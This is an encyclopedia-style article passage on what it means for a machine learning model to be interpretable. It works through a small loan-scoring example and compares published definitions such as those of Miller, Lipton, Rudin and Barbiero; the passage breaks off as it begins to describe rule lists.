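# Interpretability in machine learning as giving users cues to understand what a model did and why

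## What the definition says: users, cues, what a model did and why

In machine learning, a model is interpretable when its users have cues that let them understand what it did and why. A machine learning model is a function, fitted to data, that turns an input into an output such as a score, a label or a text. Banks use such models to sort loan applications, and hospitals use them to read scans. Many are too large for anyone to follow by inspecting them, and the people who act on an output or are affected by it often see only the output. Work on interpretability, most of it within explainable AI, tries to give those people more information.

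The wording above summarizes several related definitions. *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models* (2016) uses a very similar phrase, recommending "a better understanding of what a model does and why" wherever models make important decisions about people. Each part of the definition raises difficulties that are easy to miss, and a very small model can illustrate most of them.

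### A small loan model

Suppose that a bank scores loan applications with this function:

score = 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt − 0.8 × late payments

Income and debt are in thousands of euros, late payments is a count, and the bank refuses any application that scores below 0. An applicant earns 40, owes 15 and has paid late once. Her score is 2.0 − 1.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the bank refuses her.

A feature is one item of a model's input. This model's features are income, debt and late payments. In image models the features are usually pixels, and in text models they are words. The three weights, 0.05, −0.10 and −0.8, come from fitting the function to records of past loans.

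This is a transparent model: its form is simple enough for a person to read its workings directly. But a linear model with hundreds of factors and weights, though formally simple, would explain very little to a person, as *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) points out. The opposite of a transparent model is a black box, whose workings a person cannot read, either because they are too complicated or because the owner keeps them private. The same model can therefore be transparent to the developer, who has the formula, and a black box to the applicant, who has only a letter of refusal.

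A post hoc explanation is a cue that a separate procedure produces after training. About the simplest procedure is to change one feature and record how the output changes. If the same applicant is entered with no late payment, the score rises from −0.3 to 0.5, so the late payment lowered her score by 0.8. Anyone with the formula knew that already, but the procedure doesn't use the formula, so it would run just as well on a neural network with a billion weights. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, defend such methods partly for their convenience, since a company can replace its model and keep the form of explanation that its staff have learnt to read. They concede that where the law or ethics demands an exact explanation, a black box may be unacceptable however good the procedure.

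Cues can also be local or global. "The late payment lowered this applicant's score by 0.8" is local because it concerns one output. "Every late payment lowers the score by as much as 8,000 euros of debt does" is global because it concerns the model's overall behaviour. In the loan model the local statement follows from the global one, but this is peculiar to simple linear models. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) warns that a feature can matter globally and not locally, or the reverse. If the bank counted late payments only for people earning under 30, they would still be important to the model as a whole but would not affect our applicant's score.

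### What the model did

"What" covers the output and the inputs that went into it. The output includes the score as well as the decision. A refusal at −0.3 is much closer to acceptance than one at −3, so an applicant who knows the score can judge whether it is worth trying again next year.

The inputs belong in an explanation, though they are easy to overlook because they seem too obvious to count as one. Suppose the late payment is a clerical error. With the record corrected, the score is 0.5 and the bank approves the loan. The applicant can find the mistake from a list of the features and the values the bank entered for her, without knowing how the model works. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) requires that people be able to correct wrong input values. Age and postcode are not on the list, so an applicant who suspected that the bank had marked her down for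 her neighbourhood can see that the model did not use her address, at least directly.

Some versions of the definition extend "what a model did" to cases that never happened. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) reports a loose usage in which interpretability means understanding what a model did "or could have done". For example, if the applicant had owed 12, her score would have been exactly 0 and she would have received the loan.

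### Why it did it

"Why" refers to the causes of the output inside the model. The loan model's output can be explained completely in one line: income added 2.0, debt subtracted 1.5, the late payment subtracted 0.8, and the total fell below 0. For a large model, the complete answer would be the entire computation, which nobody could use as an explanation.

People seldom want the complete answer. Most of the researchers cited in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of work on explanation in philosophy and psychology, hold that why-questions are contrastive. Someone who asks why P happened means "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q, the foil, is what the person expected. The right answer depends on the foil, so the same loan refusal can have two true explanations. Suppose the applicant knows two people whom the bank approved. The first has the same income and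 debt as she does but has never paid late, for a score of 0.5. Compared with him, she was refused because of her late payment. The second also owes 15 and has one late payment but earns 50, for a score of 0.2. Compared with the second person, the applicant was refused because of her income.

The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that contrastive why-questions are generally easier to answer than plain ones, because it is enough to know the difference between the two cases. Some in that literature disagree that there is always a foil. They hold that people also ask plain why-questions out of curiosity, and that these call for an unbroken chain of causes. A person asking why they were unexpectedly refused seems a fairly clear case of a contrastive question.

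Causes inside the model are easily confused with causes in the world. The late payment lowered the score because its weight is −0.8, but the formula doesn't show whether paying late makes a person more likely to default. The weight might reflect something that accompanies late payment in the bank's records, such as irregular wages. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a text classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. When they explained one of its predictions, the words that influenced it included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The word was therefore a cause of the classifier's output, even though it has no connection with religion. The explanation was good, and it allowed people to recognise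 that the model was bad because they already knew something about the subject.

Explaining a decision is also different from justifying it. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) separates "why" questions from "why-should" questions. The weights show that the applicant lost 0.8 because she paid late once, but not why one late payment should weigh as much as 8,000 euros of debt. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, the expert systems of earlier decades, which reasoned from hand-written rules, had the same problem. They could put their rules into words but could not justify them.

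*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes justifying a model from contesting a decision by their scope. Justification concerns the use of a model as a whole, on everybody it might be applied to, and the developers and the institution must show that the model is reliable. Contesting a decision, or finding a way to reverse it, concerns one person's case. On this division, cues about what the loan model did and why directly help the applicant with their own case, but they are only evidence to use in arguing about whether the bank should use the model at all. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* adds that a decision may also call for an institutional explanation of who approved it and who supervises it, which information about the model's weights cannot provide.

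### Users and their questions

In the definition, "user" means anyone who has to understand the model's behaviour, including people who never use the system, such as the applicant. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), a paper from IBM Research, works through a similar loan case. In it, a loan officer wants to check a recommendation to approve a customer, and the suggested cue is a set of similar customers whom the bank also approved. A refused applicant wants to know what he could change. A bank executive cares little about single cases and wants a simpler stand-in model that shows the general pattern.

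With the loan model above, the questions and their answers look like this.

| Who asks | Question | Answer from the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Why did the bank refuse me? | Income +2.0, debt −1.5, late payment −0.8; the total, −0.3, is below 0 |
| Applicant | What would have got me the loan? | Debt of 12, or income of 46, or no late payment |
| Loan officer | Why not approve her, when we approved a man with the same income and debt? | He has no late payment, which is worth 0.8 |
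| Loan officer | What if she has since paid her debt down to 10? | The score becomes 0.2 and she qualifies |
| Developer | How does the model behave in general? | One late payment lowers the score by as much as 8,000 euros of debt does, and it takes 16,000 euros of extra income to make up for it |

A refused applicant may use an explanation to understand the decision, to find grounds to contest it, or to learn what to change. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) takes these three uses from earlier work. A single cue rarely serves all of them. "No late payment" is a correct entry in the second row of the table, but it is useless as advice if the applicant really did pay late, because she cannot undo that. If the record is wrong, it gives her grounds to contest the decision. She can work towards "Debt of 12", but it gives her no grounds for complaint.

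Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, collected such questions more systematically and sorted them into nine kinds: why, why not, what if, how (the model's general logic), how to be that (what would change the output), how to still be this (what could change without altering it), and one kind each for the training data, the output and the model's performance. They then interviewed 20 designers working on AI products at IBM about which ones their users asked. "Why" often ranked highest, especially after a surprising output. Questions about performance repeatedly ranked lowest, which surprised the researchers. The designers complained that the available methods answered "why" but not "why not". One of them worked on a tool for managing clothing stock, where an explanation would give the boot cut of a pair of jeans as the reason they would not sell. She wanted to know whether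 a skinny cut would have sold better. What-if questions ranked low, but few commercial products answered them, and people may not ask for what they have never seen. This evidence is second-hand, since the designers spoke for their users, and it comes from a single company.

Arya and colleagues (2021), in *AI Explainability 360*, report four questions that guided a financial institution's work with their software. These are more specific than a general request that a model "explain itself". Three match rows of the table: which features matter in general, which drove this decision, and what minimal change would reverse it. The fourth is whether similar inputs get the same decision. At the cut-off, the loan model can give similar applicants different decisions. With a debt of 15 and one late payment, a person earning 46,000 euros gets the loan and a person earning 45,900 does not.

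In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue against inferring what people need to know from their roles. The "consumer" of a medical model could be the doctor or the patient, and an auditor may want the same fine detail as a developer without having the developer's training. They propose describing people by what they know, counting lived experience as a kind of knowledge, and separately, by what they are trying to do. People also differ in how much detail they tolerate. Ribeiro and colleagues cite one case in which 41 rules were overwhelming and another in which a user patiently went through 29,050.

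### What a cue is

A cue is a partial piece of information from which a user infers something about the model. Examples include the loan model's weights, a score, a highlighted word, a similar past case, or a sentence such as "with a debt of 12 you would have qualified". The term fits the organisational theorist Karl Weick's account of understanding, which *Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) applies to machine learning.

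Weick studied sensemaking, the process by which people come to terms with events that surprise them. People notice only a fragment of the situation, usually one that is unusual or that they were already primed to see, and interpret it in light of their circumstances. Weick described these extracted cues as "seeds from which people develop a larger sense of what may be occurring". People then treat the fragment as representing the whole situation, and they stop looking once they have a story that is good enough to act on. They put plausibility before accuracy, mostly because there is too much information to absorb and nobody can tell in the moment whether an interpretation is accurate.

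The applicant's letter lists one item, "late payment: −0.8", and she concludes that the bank rejects anyone who has ever paid late. This fits everything she has seen, but it is false, because a person who earns 60, owes 10 and has paid late once scores 1.2 and gets the loan. The letter was accurate, but she drew the wrong conclusion from it, so the definition has to require more than giving users true information.

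Kaur and colleagues give several examples. In one, a marketing company uses software to rate candidates for a sales job from video interviews. The explanation shows that candidate A scored well for smiling and seeming enthusiastic, and it also includes both candidates' qualifications. The recruiters notice the smile, which fits their idea of a salesperson, and hire A although B is better qualified. In another, a platform removes a woman's posts against vaccination and lists the contributing factors, including her predicted political affiliation. She settles on that factor without considering the others, because it lets her keep her view of herself.

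Their third case starts from a real finding that a model for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays sometimes relied on the markers that label the left or right side of the image. These markers varied with how the image was taken and happened to correlate with the diagnosis in the data. A heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output, revealed this by highlighting areas outside the lungs. Kaur and colleagues imagine a radiologist who sees the highlighted edges but explains this evidence away, reasoning that the patient must have been coughing and moved.

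Kaur and colleagues offer these as illustrations, not as proof that people behave this way, though they cite studies in which both practitioners and lay users trusted models too much after seeing explanations. Only experiments on users can show how far that generalises. The theory suggests having the radiologist form a view of the image before the heatmap appears, since an explanation that arrives first removes the need to think.

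The faithfulness of a cue is the degree to which it reflects what the model computed, and its plausibility is the degree to which it seems convincing to a person. A letter that attributed the refusal to a short employment history would be plausible but entirely unfaithful, because the loan model has no such feature. The word "Posting" was a faithful but implausible cue to the newsgroup classifier, and its implausibility revealed that something was wrong with the classifier.

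A cue can also fail before anyone draws a conclusion from it. *See What I Mean?* (2025) divides the reader's task into perceiving an explanation, working out its structure and drawing meaning from it. A pale yellow heatmap on a white background fails at the first stage, and a decision tree with more than twenty nested branches fails at the second.

### The closest relatives

Several published definitions, most of them of an explanation, come close to this one. For Ribeiro and colleagues, explaining a prediction means presenting "textual or visual artifacts that provide qualitative understanding" of how the parts of the input relate to the output. This describes a local cue, so it fits the first row of the loan table but not the developer's question about the model in general. For that question, they propose showing a selection of explained predictions. In *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020),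 Ras, Xie and colleagues define an explanation more broadly, as any information that helps the user understand, and tell others, why the model shows a pattern of decisions and how single decisions come about. They add that the form of an explanation usually depends on the data, with heatmaps for images, highlighted words for text and rules for tables. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024) treats an explanation as a tool that need not capture a model's full behaviour, which is close to calling it a cue.

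Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compare four earlier definitions. Three require that the information make its audience understand, while the fourth requires only that it contribute to their understanding. They adopt the weaker verb, arguing that one piece of information is seldom enough and that explaining usually goes back and forth. Their own definition also specifies a target group, a context and a goal, so "debt took off 1.5" might count as an explanation for the loan officer but not for the applicant. They also propose adding a requirement that explanations be correct. The definition in terms of cues has no explicit correctness requirement. It requires that users be able to understand what the model did from the cues they have, and a misleading cue fails that requirement only if somebody compares it with the model.

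## Choosing a definition: how this one compares with its rivals

Definitions of interpretability differ mainly in what a person must be able to do with a model. Some require her to understand what caused a decision, and others require her to predict the next one. A few mainly concern the form of the model. Because a model can meet one definition and fail another, a bank that calls its loan model interpretable tells people very little unless it says which definition it means.

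### Understanding the cause and predicting the result

Tim Miller's definition is the closest rival. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, he measures interpretability by how well an observer can understand the cause of a decision, a definition he credits to a 2017 survey by Biran and Cotton. He leaves open whether that understanding comes from an explanation or from a model simple enough not to need one. The definition in terms of cues is a little wider, since it covers what the model did as well as why. For example, the applicant's score of −0.3 is a useful cue even though it isn't the cause of anything.

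Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, call a method interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. This definition is easier to test because nobody has to decide what "understand" means. The bank can give a loan officer the formula and ten new applications, count how many of the formula's decisions he predicts correctly, and time him. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Interpretability* gives a graded version, the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result, alongside Miller's definition.

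Being able to predict a model's decisions is different from understanding them. Suppose a bank's model approves 99 in every 100 applicants. Someone who always guesses "approved" will be right 99% of the time without knowing anything about how the model decides. Conversely, an applicant who learns that she would have got the loan with a debt of 12 knows something true and useful about her refusal, but still can't predict the decision on her neighbour's application. Prediction is also a very demanding standard for a model that does something people cannot do. If loan officers could correctly and efficiently predict every decision, the bank would have little reason to run the model, except perhaps to save their time.

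### Understandable terms and understandable models

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, started from a dictionary entry and defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". This does not specify what the system should present, so "Your application did not meet our lending criteria" could qualify even though it doesn't tell the applicant which criteria they failed to meet. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledged that a formal definition of explanation remained elusive, and proposed deriving working definitions from experiments.

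"Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" criticized much research for relying on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". A researcher would declare some class of models interpretable, such as linear models with few non-zero weights or lists of if-then rules, and then look for the most accurate model in that class. This doesn't show whether all the models in the class are equally interpretable, or how to compare a model that uses a few features with one that uses a few typical examples.

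The computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, divided the concept in two. (He is not the philosopher Peter Lipton, whose work on contrastive questions came up earlier.) Some researchers mean transparency, which concerns how the model works, and others mean post hoc explanation, which concerns what else one can learn from it. He then found three forms of transparency:

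- A model has simulatability if a person can work through every calculation behind an output in a reasonable time.
- It has decomposability if each input, weight and calculation makes sense by itself.
- It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training procedure, for instance because they can prove that it will settle on a single solution.

The loan model has all three, but it could lose one without losing the others. If the bank replaced income, debt and late payments with three composite numbers from a statistical procedure, the formula would be just as short and the applicant could still do the sum, but she wouldn't know what the numbers meant. Lipton also warns that intuitive-looking weights can be fragile. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age, infancy or a weak immune system, because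 the people most likely to fall ill may also be the most likely to get vaccinated. Algorithmic transparency matters to a developer who has to refit the model every month, but hardly at all to an applicant.

Lipton notes that human decisions have none of these forms of transparency. People explain their decisions afterwards, and the process they use to explain may be quite separate from the one they used to decide. Anyone who accepts a loan officer's spoken reasons therefore already accepts some kind of post hoc interpretability. Under the definition in terms of cues, both transparency and post hoc interpretability can count, because a weight that the applicant reads off the formula is a cue, and so is a list of similar past cases.

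Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that no all-purpose definition is possible, because what makes a model interpretable varies with the domain. She says an interpretable model is usually one whose designers have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the subject. In many problems with tabular data, the useful constraint is to keep the number of features small, since people can handle only seven things at once, give or take two. Other constraints are weaker. For example, a designer could build a neural network for credit scoring in which more debt never raises the score. Nobody could follow its arithmetic, but applicants would know that paying off a debt would not lower their scores.

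Unlike the cue definition, Rudin's gives the engineer something to do before training. It also excludes a black box with a separate explanation. She argues that an explanation that matched the black box everywhere would make the black box unnecessary, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere.

### Knowledge about borrowers

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, are interested in something else. They define interpretable machine learning as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in the data. For the loan model, that would be knowledge about borrowers, for example that people who pay late tend to default, and the model is only the instrument. They judge an interpretation by three standards:

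- Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the world.
- Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned.
- Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into the problem it cares about.

Relevancy has to be judged for a particular audience, much as the cue definition has to specify a user. A doctor diagnosing one patient needs different things from a model than an engineer checking an image classifier for racial discrimination. Descriptive accuracy is close to what this account calls faithfulness. The two definitions differ most on predictive accuracy. If the loan model predicts defaults badly, its weights reveal almost nothing about borrowers, so under the definition of Murdoch and colleagues there is little worth extracting. The applicant still needs to know why the model refused her, perhaps more than she would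 if it predicted well.

They also advise against interpreting any part of a model that changes a lot when the data change a little. Suppose the bank refits the loan model without a tenth of its records and the weight on late payments moves from −0.8 to −0.2. A statistician should then stop drawing conclusions about late payers. But the weight of −0.8 is still the true reason the applicant was refused, and the instability shows her that she would have scored 0.3 and received the loan if the weight had been −0.2.

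### Reaching the same output by one's own reasoning

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, tried to make the prediction definition exact. There are two ways to get from a loan application to a decision in the user's own words. One is to run the model and translate its output, so that a score below 0 becomes "refused". The other is to translate the input, so that a 1 in the third column becomes "has paid late once", and let the user reason from there. The model is interpretable to that user if both ways lead to the same answer for every possible input. With m for the model, h for the user's reasoning and τ for the translation, the condition is:

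τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x

They call this inference equivariance. Suppose a loan officer has watched the loan model and settled on a rule: refuse if debt exceeds 10 and any payment was late. The table compares his rule's decisions with the model's for four applicants.

| Income, debt, late payments | Model's score | Model's decision | Officer's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 15, 1 | −0.3 | Refuse | Refuse |
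| 40, 5, 0 | 1.5 | Approve | Approve |
| 50, 20, 0 | 0.5 | Approve | Approve |
| 60, 15, 1 | 0.7 | Approve | Refuse |

The rule fails for the applicant who earns 60. It can also fail in the other direction. Someone who earns 20, owes 15 and has never paid late scores −0.5, but the officer would approve him. Because the two ways agree on some inputs and not on others, the loan model is partially interpretable to this officer. Barbiero and colleagues treat interpretability as a spectrum for this reason. They also note that in principle every function is interpretable to some possible user, so calling a model interpretable is meaningless without specifying the user.

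The officer describes the applicant who earns 40 and the applicant who earns 60 in the same words, "debt over 10, has paid late", but the model refuses one and approves the other, so no rule in those words could predict both decisions. He needs to see a case that doesn't fit his understanding of the model. Kim and colleagues proposed showing people such cases, which they call criticism, alongside typical ones, because typical cases alone rarely convey what complex data are like.

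If the officer had met only the three applicants on whom he and the model agree, his rule would have looked sound. Agreement on a sample doesn't guarantee agreement on the other inputs, and if nobody can read the model, checking them all soon becomes impossible as features are added. If each feature is a yes-or-no answer, every additional feature doubles the number of possible inputs. Ten features give 1,024 inputs. A hundred give about 1.3 × 10^30, which a computer checking a billion inputs per second would need about 40 trillion years to get through.

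Barbiero and colleagues propose checking a small set of concepts instead of the raw features. With ten yes-or-no concepts in place of 100 features, there are 1,024 cases to check. The concepts must carry enough information that someone who knows them would learn nothing more about the decision from the features. The translation must also preserve meaning, so that the user's word picks out the same things as the model's. The officer's two concepts fail the first requirement, since someone who knows both would still learn more about the decision from income.

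They state as a theorem that checking takes fewer steps than the full count only if such concepts exist. This seems right only for checking case by case. If the officer learns and uses the bank's formula, we can tell without checking each case that he and the model will always agree, because they use the same formula. The exponential number of steps comes from treating the model as a black box.

A second difficulty is that a user can predict a model's decisions correctly and still misunderstand the "why" in the definition. Suppose a bank's model approves only people who have both a job and a current account, and a clerk has mixed up the two columns. He will predict every decision correctly, because approval requires a yes in both columns. But he will tell an applicant who has a job and no account that she must find work. Barbiero and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone swaps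 the Latin words for "zero" and "one" and still judges correctly whether a digit is even. They conclude that a user needs some additional way of matching concepts to the right words. They also regard Miller's definition as closely aligned with the one based on prediction. That may be true for a user who has all the words right, but the clerk predicts every decision and still gets the reasons for some rejections wrong.

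*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, June 2026) extended the theory to a user with a fixed vocabulary, a settled meaning for each word, and limited time or computing power. A model must meet three conditions to be interpretable to such a user.

The first is that each concept means the same thing in the model as it does to the user. The test is whether changes that increase the concept in the user's sense also increase it in the model. Suppose a bank's "debt" column records the share of a credit limit that a person has used. An applicant who owes 5 against a limit of 10 has used 50%. If she borrows 2 more and the bank raises her limit to 20, she has used 35%. She owes more than before, but the model's value for her debt has fallen. This could happen in practice, since Lipton mentions that people improve their credit ratings by asking for higher limits while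 spending the same.

The other two conditions are that the concepts alone determine the output, and that the model combines them in a way the user can manage. A rule with a thousand clauses may be well defined, but no human can use it. The loan model meets all three conditions for anyone who understands its features and can do the sum.

The 2026 paper also reports language models built to satisfy such conditions that perform as well as comparable opaque ones. The researchers conclude that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from how people design models. Rudin had already called it a myth that this trade-off is necessary, relying mainly on evidence from tabular data. But the theory assumes an idealised user who has an exact meaning for every word. A real applicant may have only a rough idea of what "debt" covers, and the theory can't show whether she would understand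 a model built this way.

### Four cases

The definitions give different results on four cases:

- the loan model, with its formula in the user's hands;
- a linear model of the same kind with 500 features;
- a neural network that refuses the applicant, together with a short list of reasons that is true to what the network computed;
- the same network with a convincing but false reason, such as a short employment history, which it does not use.

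| Definition | Loan model | Linear, 500 features | Network, true reasons | Network, false reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cues for understanding | Yes | Yes, if a few cues can cover the decision | Yes, for this decision | No, though the user may think so |
| Understanding the cause | Yes | Partly | Yes, for this decision | No |
| Predicting the result | Yes | No: correct but slow | Seldom | Seldom, and then by luck |
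| Understandable terms | Yes | Not as it stands | Yes | Yes, unless "explain" implies truth |
| Transparency or post hoc explanation | Transparent | Decomposable, not simulatable | Post hoc only | Post hoc and misleading |
| Relevant knowledge from data | Yes, if it predicts well | Only if most weights are near zero | Yes, if it predicts well | No |
| Constrained form | Yes | Usually not | No | No |
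| Same output by own reasoning | Yes, for a user who can do the sum | Yes with a spreadsheet; no for a user with limits | Partly | Only where the false reason happens to fit |

All the definitions accept the loan model, and it is useless for choosing between them.

The model with 500 features shows how much depends on efficiency. At five seconds per multiplication, a person would need over 40 minutes to calculate one score by hand. She would get the right score and might understand every weight, but she could hardly keep the whole model in mind. Lipton concludes that a linear model isn't always more interpretable than a neural network, and that a very large one could be less transparent than a compact network.

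Cues do better here when three features account for most of the score, because a letter that names them gives the applicant what she needs. But suppose her score of −0.3 is the sum of hundreds of small contributions, and the three largest lower it by 0.02 each. Without them she would still score −0.24 and the bank would still refuse her. A letter naming those three would be accurate but would give her the wrong idea of why the bank refused her.

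The neural network with a true list of reasons is the most important case in practice, because banks and hospitals could provide such lists for large models today. Rudin would reject it. It usually fails the prediction definition, since the reasons for one refusal don't let the user predict what the network will do with the next application. It meets Miller's definition and the definition in terms of cues, but only for the reasons it lists. Whether this counts in favour of those definitions depends on what the user wants to do. The list may be enough for an applicant dealing with one refusal, but not for an auditor who has to vouch for the network's behaviour on everybody.

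The false reason meets only Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, and only if "explain" is read loosely, though it can also meet the prediction definition by accident. If people with short employment histories also tend to pay late, an officer who believes the false reason will predict many of the refusals correctly. Someone may also have a motive to give the false reason. Miller observes that people use explanations to persuade as well as to inform, and that when the aim is to win a person's trust, a convincing explanation may work better than the likelier one. The bank's goal then differs from the applicant's. Lipton similarly warns that people who tune explanations to please their readers may end up, deliberately or not, with plausible but misleading ones. He compares this to college admissions, where officials have cited "leadership" or "originality" as the reason for decisions that often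 hid discrimination.

### What "giving cues" leaves out

Taken literally, "giving cues" describes something the bank does, and the bank could do it with very little effort. The cue "Income was among the factors we considered" is true of the bank's loan model, but also of almost any other lender's. The fuller wording, that users have cues from which they can understand what the model did and why, is much stronger, but the two are easy to confuse. A developer who adds a chart to a screen has given a cue, but the model has become interpretable only if the people looking at the chart can now answer their questions.

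The definition also gives no scale for comparing models. Molnar can call one model more interpretable than another if people find its decisions easier to comprehend, and Barbiero and colleagues can measure the share of inputs on which a user agrees with the model. With cues alone, it is hard to say whether a network with a good list of reasons is more or less interpretable than a linear model with 500 features. The definition does not help much with design either. Barbiero and colleagues complain that earlier definitions are generally not "actionable", meaning that nobody can derive from them how to build an interpretable model. The complaint is fair here, because a bank can satisfy the definition by improving the letters that explain its decisions, without changing its model.

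On the other hand, the definition applies even to models that no one could simulate or predict, which includes most models now in use. It applies to one decision at a time, which is all the applicant has. It also allows for different users without a new definition for each. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that the explanation a person needs depends on how much time she can spend on it. Someone at a hospital bedside has to grasp it quickly, while a scientist or an anti-discrimination investigator may be willing to spend hours. A rule about the form of the model would have to serve all of them at once. Under this definition, a bank can give its officers three numbers and give an auditor the formula and a week to study it.

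The rival definitions are also useful for testing whether cues have worked. Descriptive accuracy, borrowed from Murdoch and colleagues, adds the requirement that cues be true, which the cue definition doesn't state. Asking a user to predict the model's decisions is one way to measure whether she has understood, provided that she couldn't get every question right by always guessing "approved". The example of the clerk suggests also asking her for reasons. The cue definition then states the aim, and the stricter definitions help to check whether it has been met. That seems better than choosing one definition and discarding the others, although it takes more work than using a single score.

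### Whether the concept is confused or unnecessary

Lipton's objection applies to all of these definitions. He argues that papers rarely define the word when they call their models interpretable, so either everyone agrees on an unwritten meaning, or the term is ill-defined and claims that use it have a "quasi-scientific character". He concludes that it is ill-defined because the aims and methods in the literature vary so much. Some researchers want interpretability in order to trust a model, others to find causes, get more information out of the model or check for fairness. These aims have different requirements. If trust just means confidence that a model performs well, for example, high enough accuracy is sufficient and interpretability adds nothing.

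His remedy is fairly mild. Anyone who claims interpretability should fix a specific definition, and anyone who offers post hoc explanations should state an objective and show evidence that the explanations achieve it. The definition in terms of cues can meet this demand if people specify the user and the question. "The loan model is interpretable" is vague, but somebody could test the claim "From this letter, refused applicants can tell which of their details counted against them, and by how much" and find it false. His objection is therefore much weaker against a definition made specific in this way than against the word "interpretable" alone.

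Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, trace the confusion to people treating "explainable", "understandable" and "interpretable" as synonyms. They argue that neural networks are already explainable, in senses that philosophers of science have used for decades. In one of these senses, to explain something is to deduce it from laws and particular facts. Their example is a network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. The grade follows from the value of every input, every weight and connection, and the rule that the network assigns an image to its most probable class. A list of all these would be enormous, but the grade would still follow from it. The complexity makes the explanation harder to understand, and understanding also depends on the person. On this view, any trade-off with accuracy is in how well people understand a model, not in whether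 it can be explained.

Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as something one does to an explanation to get another, more understandable one. With the 500-feature model, the full sum is the explanation, and a short summary of the main contributions would be an interpretation of it. The false reason would be neither, because they hold that an explanation has to map accurately onto the world. This definition fits the idea of a cue fairly well, although some cues, such as a similar past case, don't obviously start as explanations.

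Philosophers who think that an explanation must produce understanding in its audience will object that a list of millions of weights explains nothing to a patient. Erasmus and colleagues reply that a person can have an explanation without understanding it, which is a normal stage in learning, and they accept that their view admits many unsatisfying explanations. This dispute matters little for choosing a definition, because both sides agree that the patient doesn't yet understand, and the definition in terms of cues is about whether the user understands.

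A more radical objection is that nobody needs the concept. In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan argues that the search for definitions of interpretability and related terms is misguided. As Erasmus and colleagues report her argument, this search narrows the possible solutions to the problems that opaque models cause, until the only one left is to make the models more transparent. They find her claim that other solutions exist compelling, but reply that it is no reason to give up on defining the term, particularly when people use it so confusedly. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote makes a related argument about medicine. He argues that opacity is a problem there insofar as it may undermine particular purposes, namely ensuring that a model works beyond the setting where its developers trained it, and helping clinicians and machines decide well together. He considers three strategies: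 explainable AI, models that are interpretable by design, and reliabilism, which broadly means relying on a model because of its record of being right.

Doshi-Velez and Kim agree with part of this. They think that systems which sort post by postal code or help aircraft avoid collisions need no explanation, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because people have studied the problem thoroughly and tested the system in real use. Explanation becomes necessary, they argue, when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete. They distinguish this from uncertainty that can be quantified and reasoned with, such as engineers' uncertainty about a missile's position. A bank that wants its lending to be fair can't write down in advance every way in which a model might be unfair and test for each. Similarly, a clinical system designed only to control cholesterol may not account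 for whether patients will keep to the treatment. Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanations "one of" the ways to bring such gaps to light, so Krishnan can argue for others without contradicting them.

A case that Lipton retells shows the limits of relying on a model's good record instead of an explanation. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, presumably because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. The prediction was right on past records, but if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients might have received less of the treatment that had kept them alive. Testing on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed this problem, but a person who saw the weight on asthma could have been suspicious at once. A careful trial of the model in use might also have caught it, but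 patients in the trial could have been harmed.

A model's good track record also doesn't help the applicant if her late payment is a clerical error, because she still needs to see what the bank entered. Krishnan could reasonably answer that a right to inspect one's file would solve this without any theory of interpretability. But the entries in the file are information about what the model did in the applicant's case, so under the cue definition, a right to inspect them makes the model more interpretable to her.

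## Cues for tabular data

Tabular data have one row for each case and one column for each feature, like the bank's records of past loans. It is easier to give cues about a table than about an image because most columns already have names that people use, while a single pixel means nothing on its own. The bank must first decide whether to fit a model that people can read, which serves as its own cue, or to fit an opaque model and produce cues for it afterwards.

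### Models that people can read

The loan model is a linear score, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A reader can see from the formula how much each feature affects the score and how much of one feature offsets another, and can work out any applicant's result. A scoring system is a linear score with small whole numbers for weights, which people can add up in their heads. Doctors have drawn up hundreds of them by hand. Rudin shows one that an algorithm learned from data, which predicts whether someone released from prison will be arrested within three years. Four of its five items, such as being 18 to 24 at release, each add a point, and the fifth, being 40 or older, subtracts one. A total of 1 means a risk of 50%, and a total of 4 means 95.3%.

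A rule list is a chain of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits decides the output. Another of Rudin's examples predicts arrest within two years:

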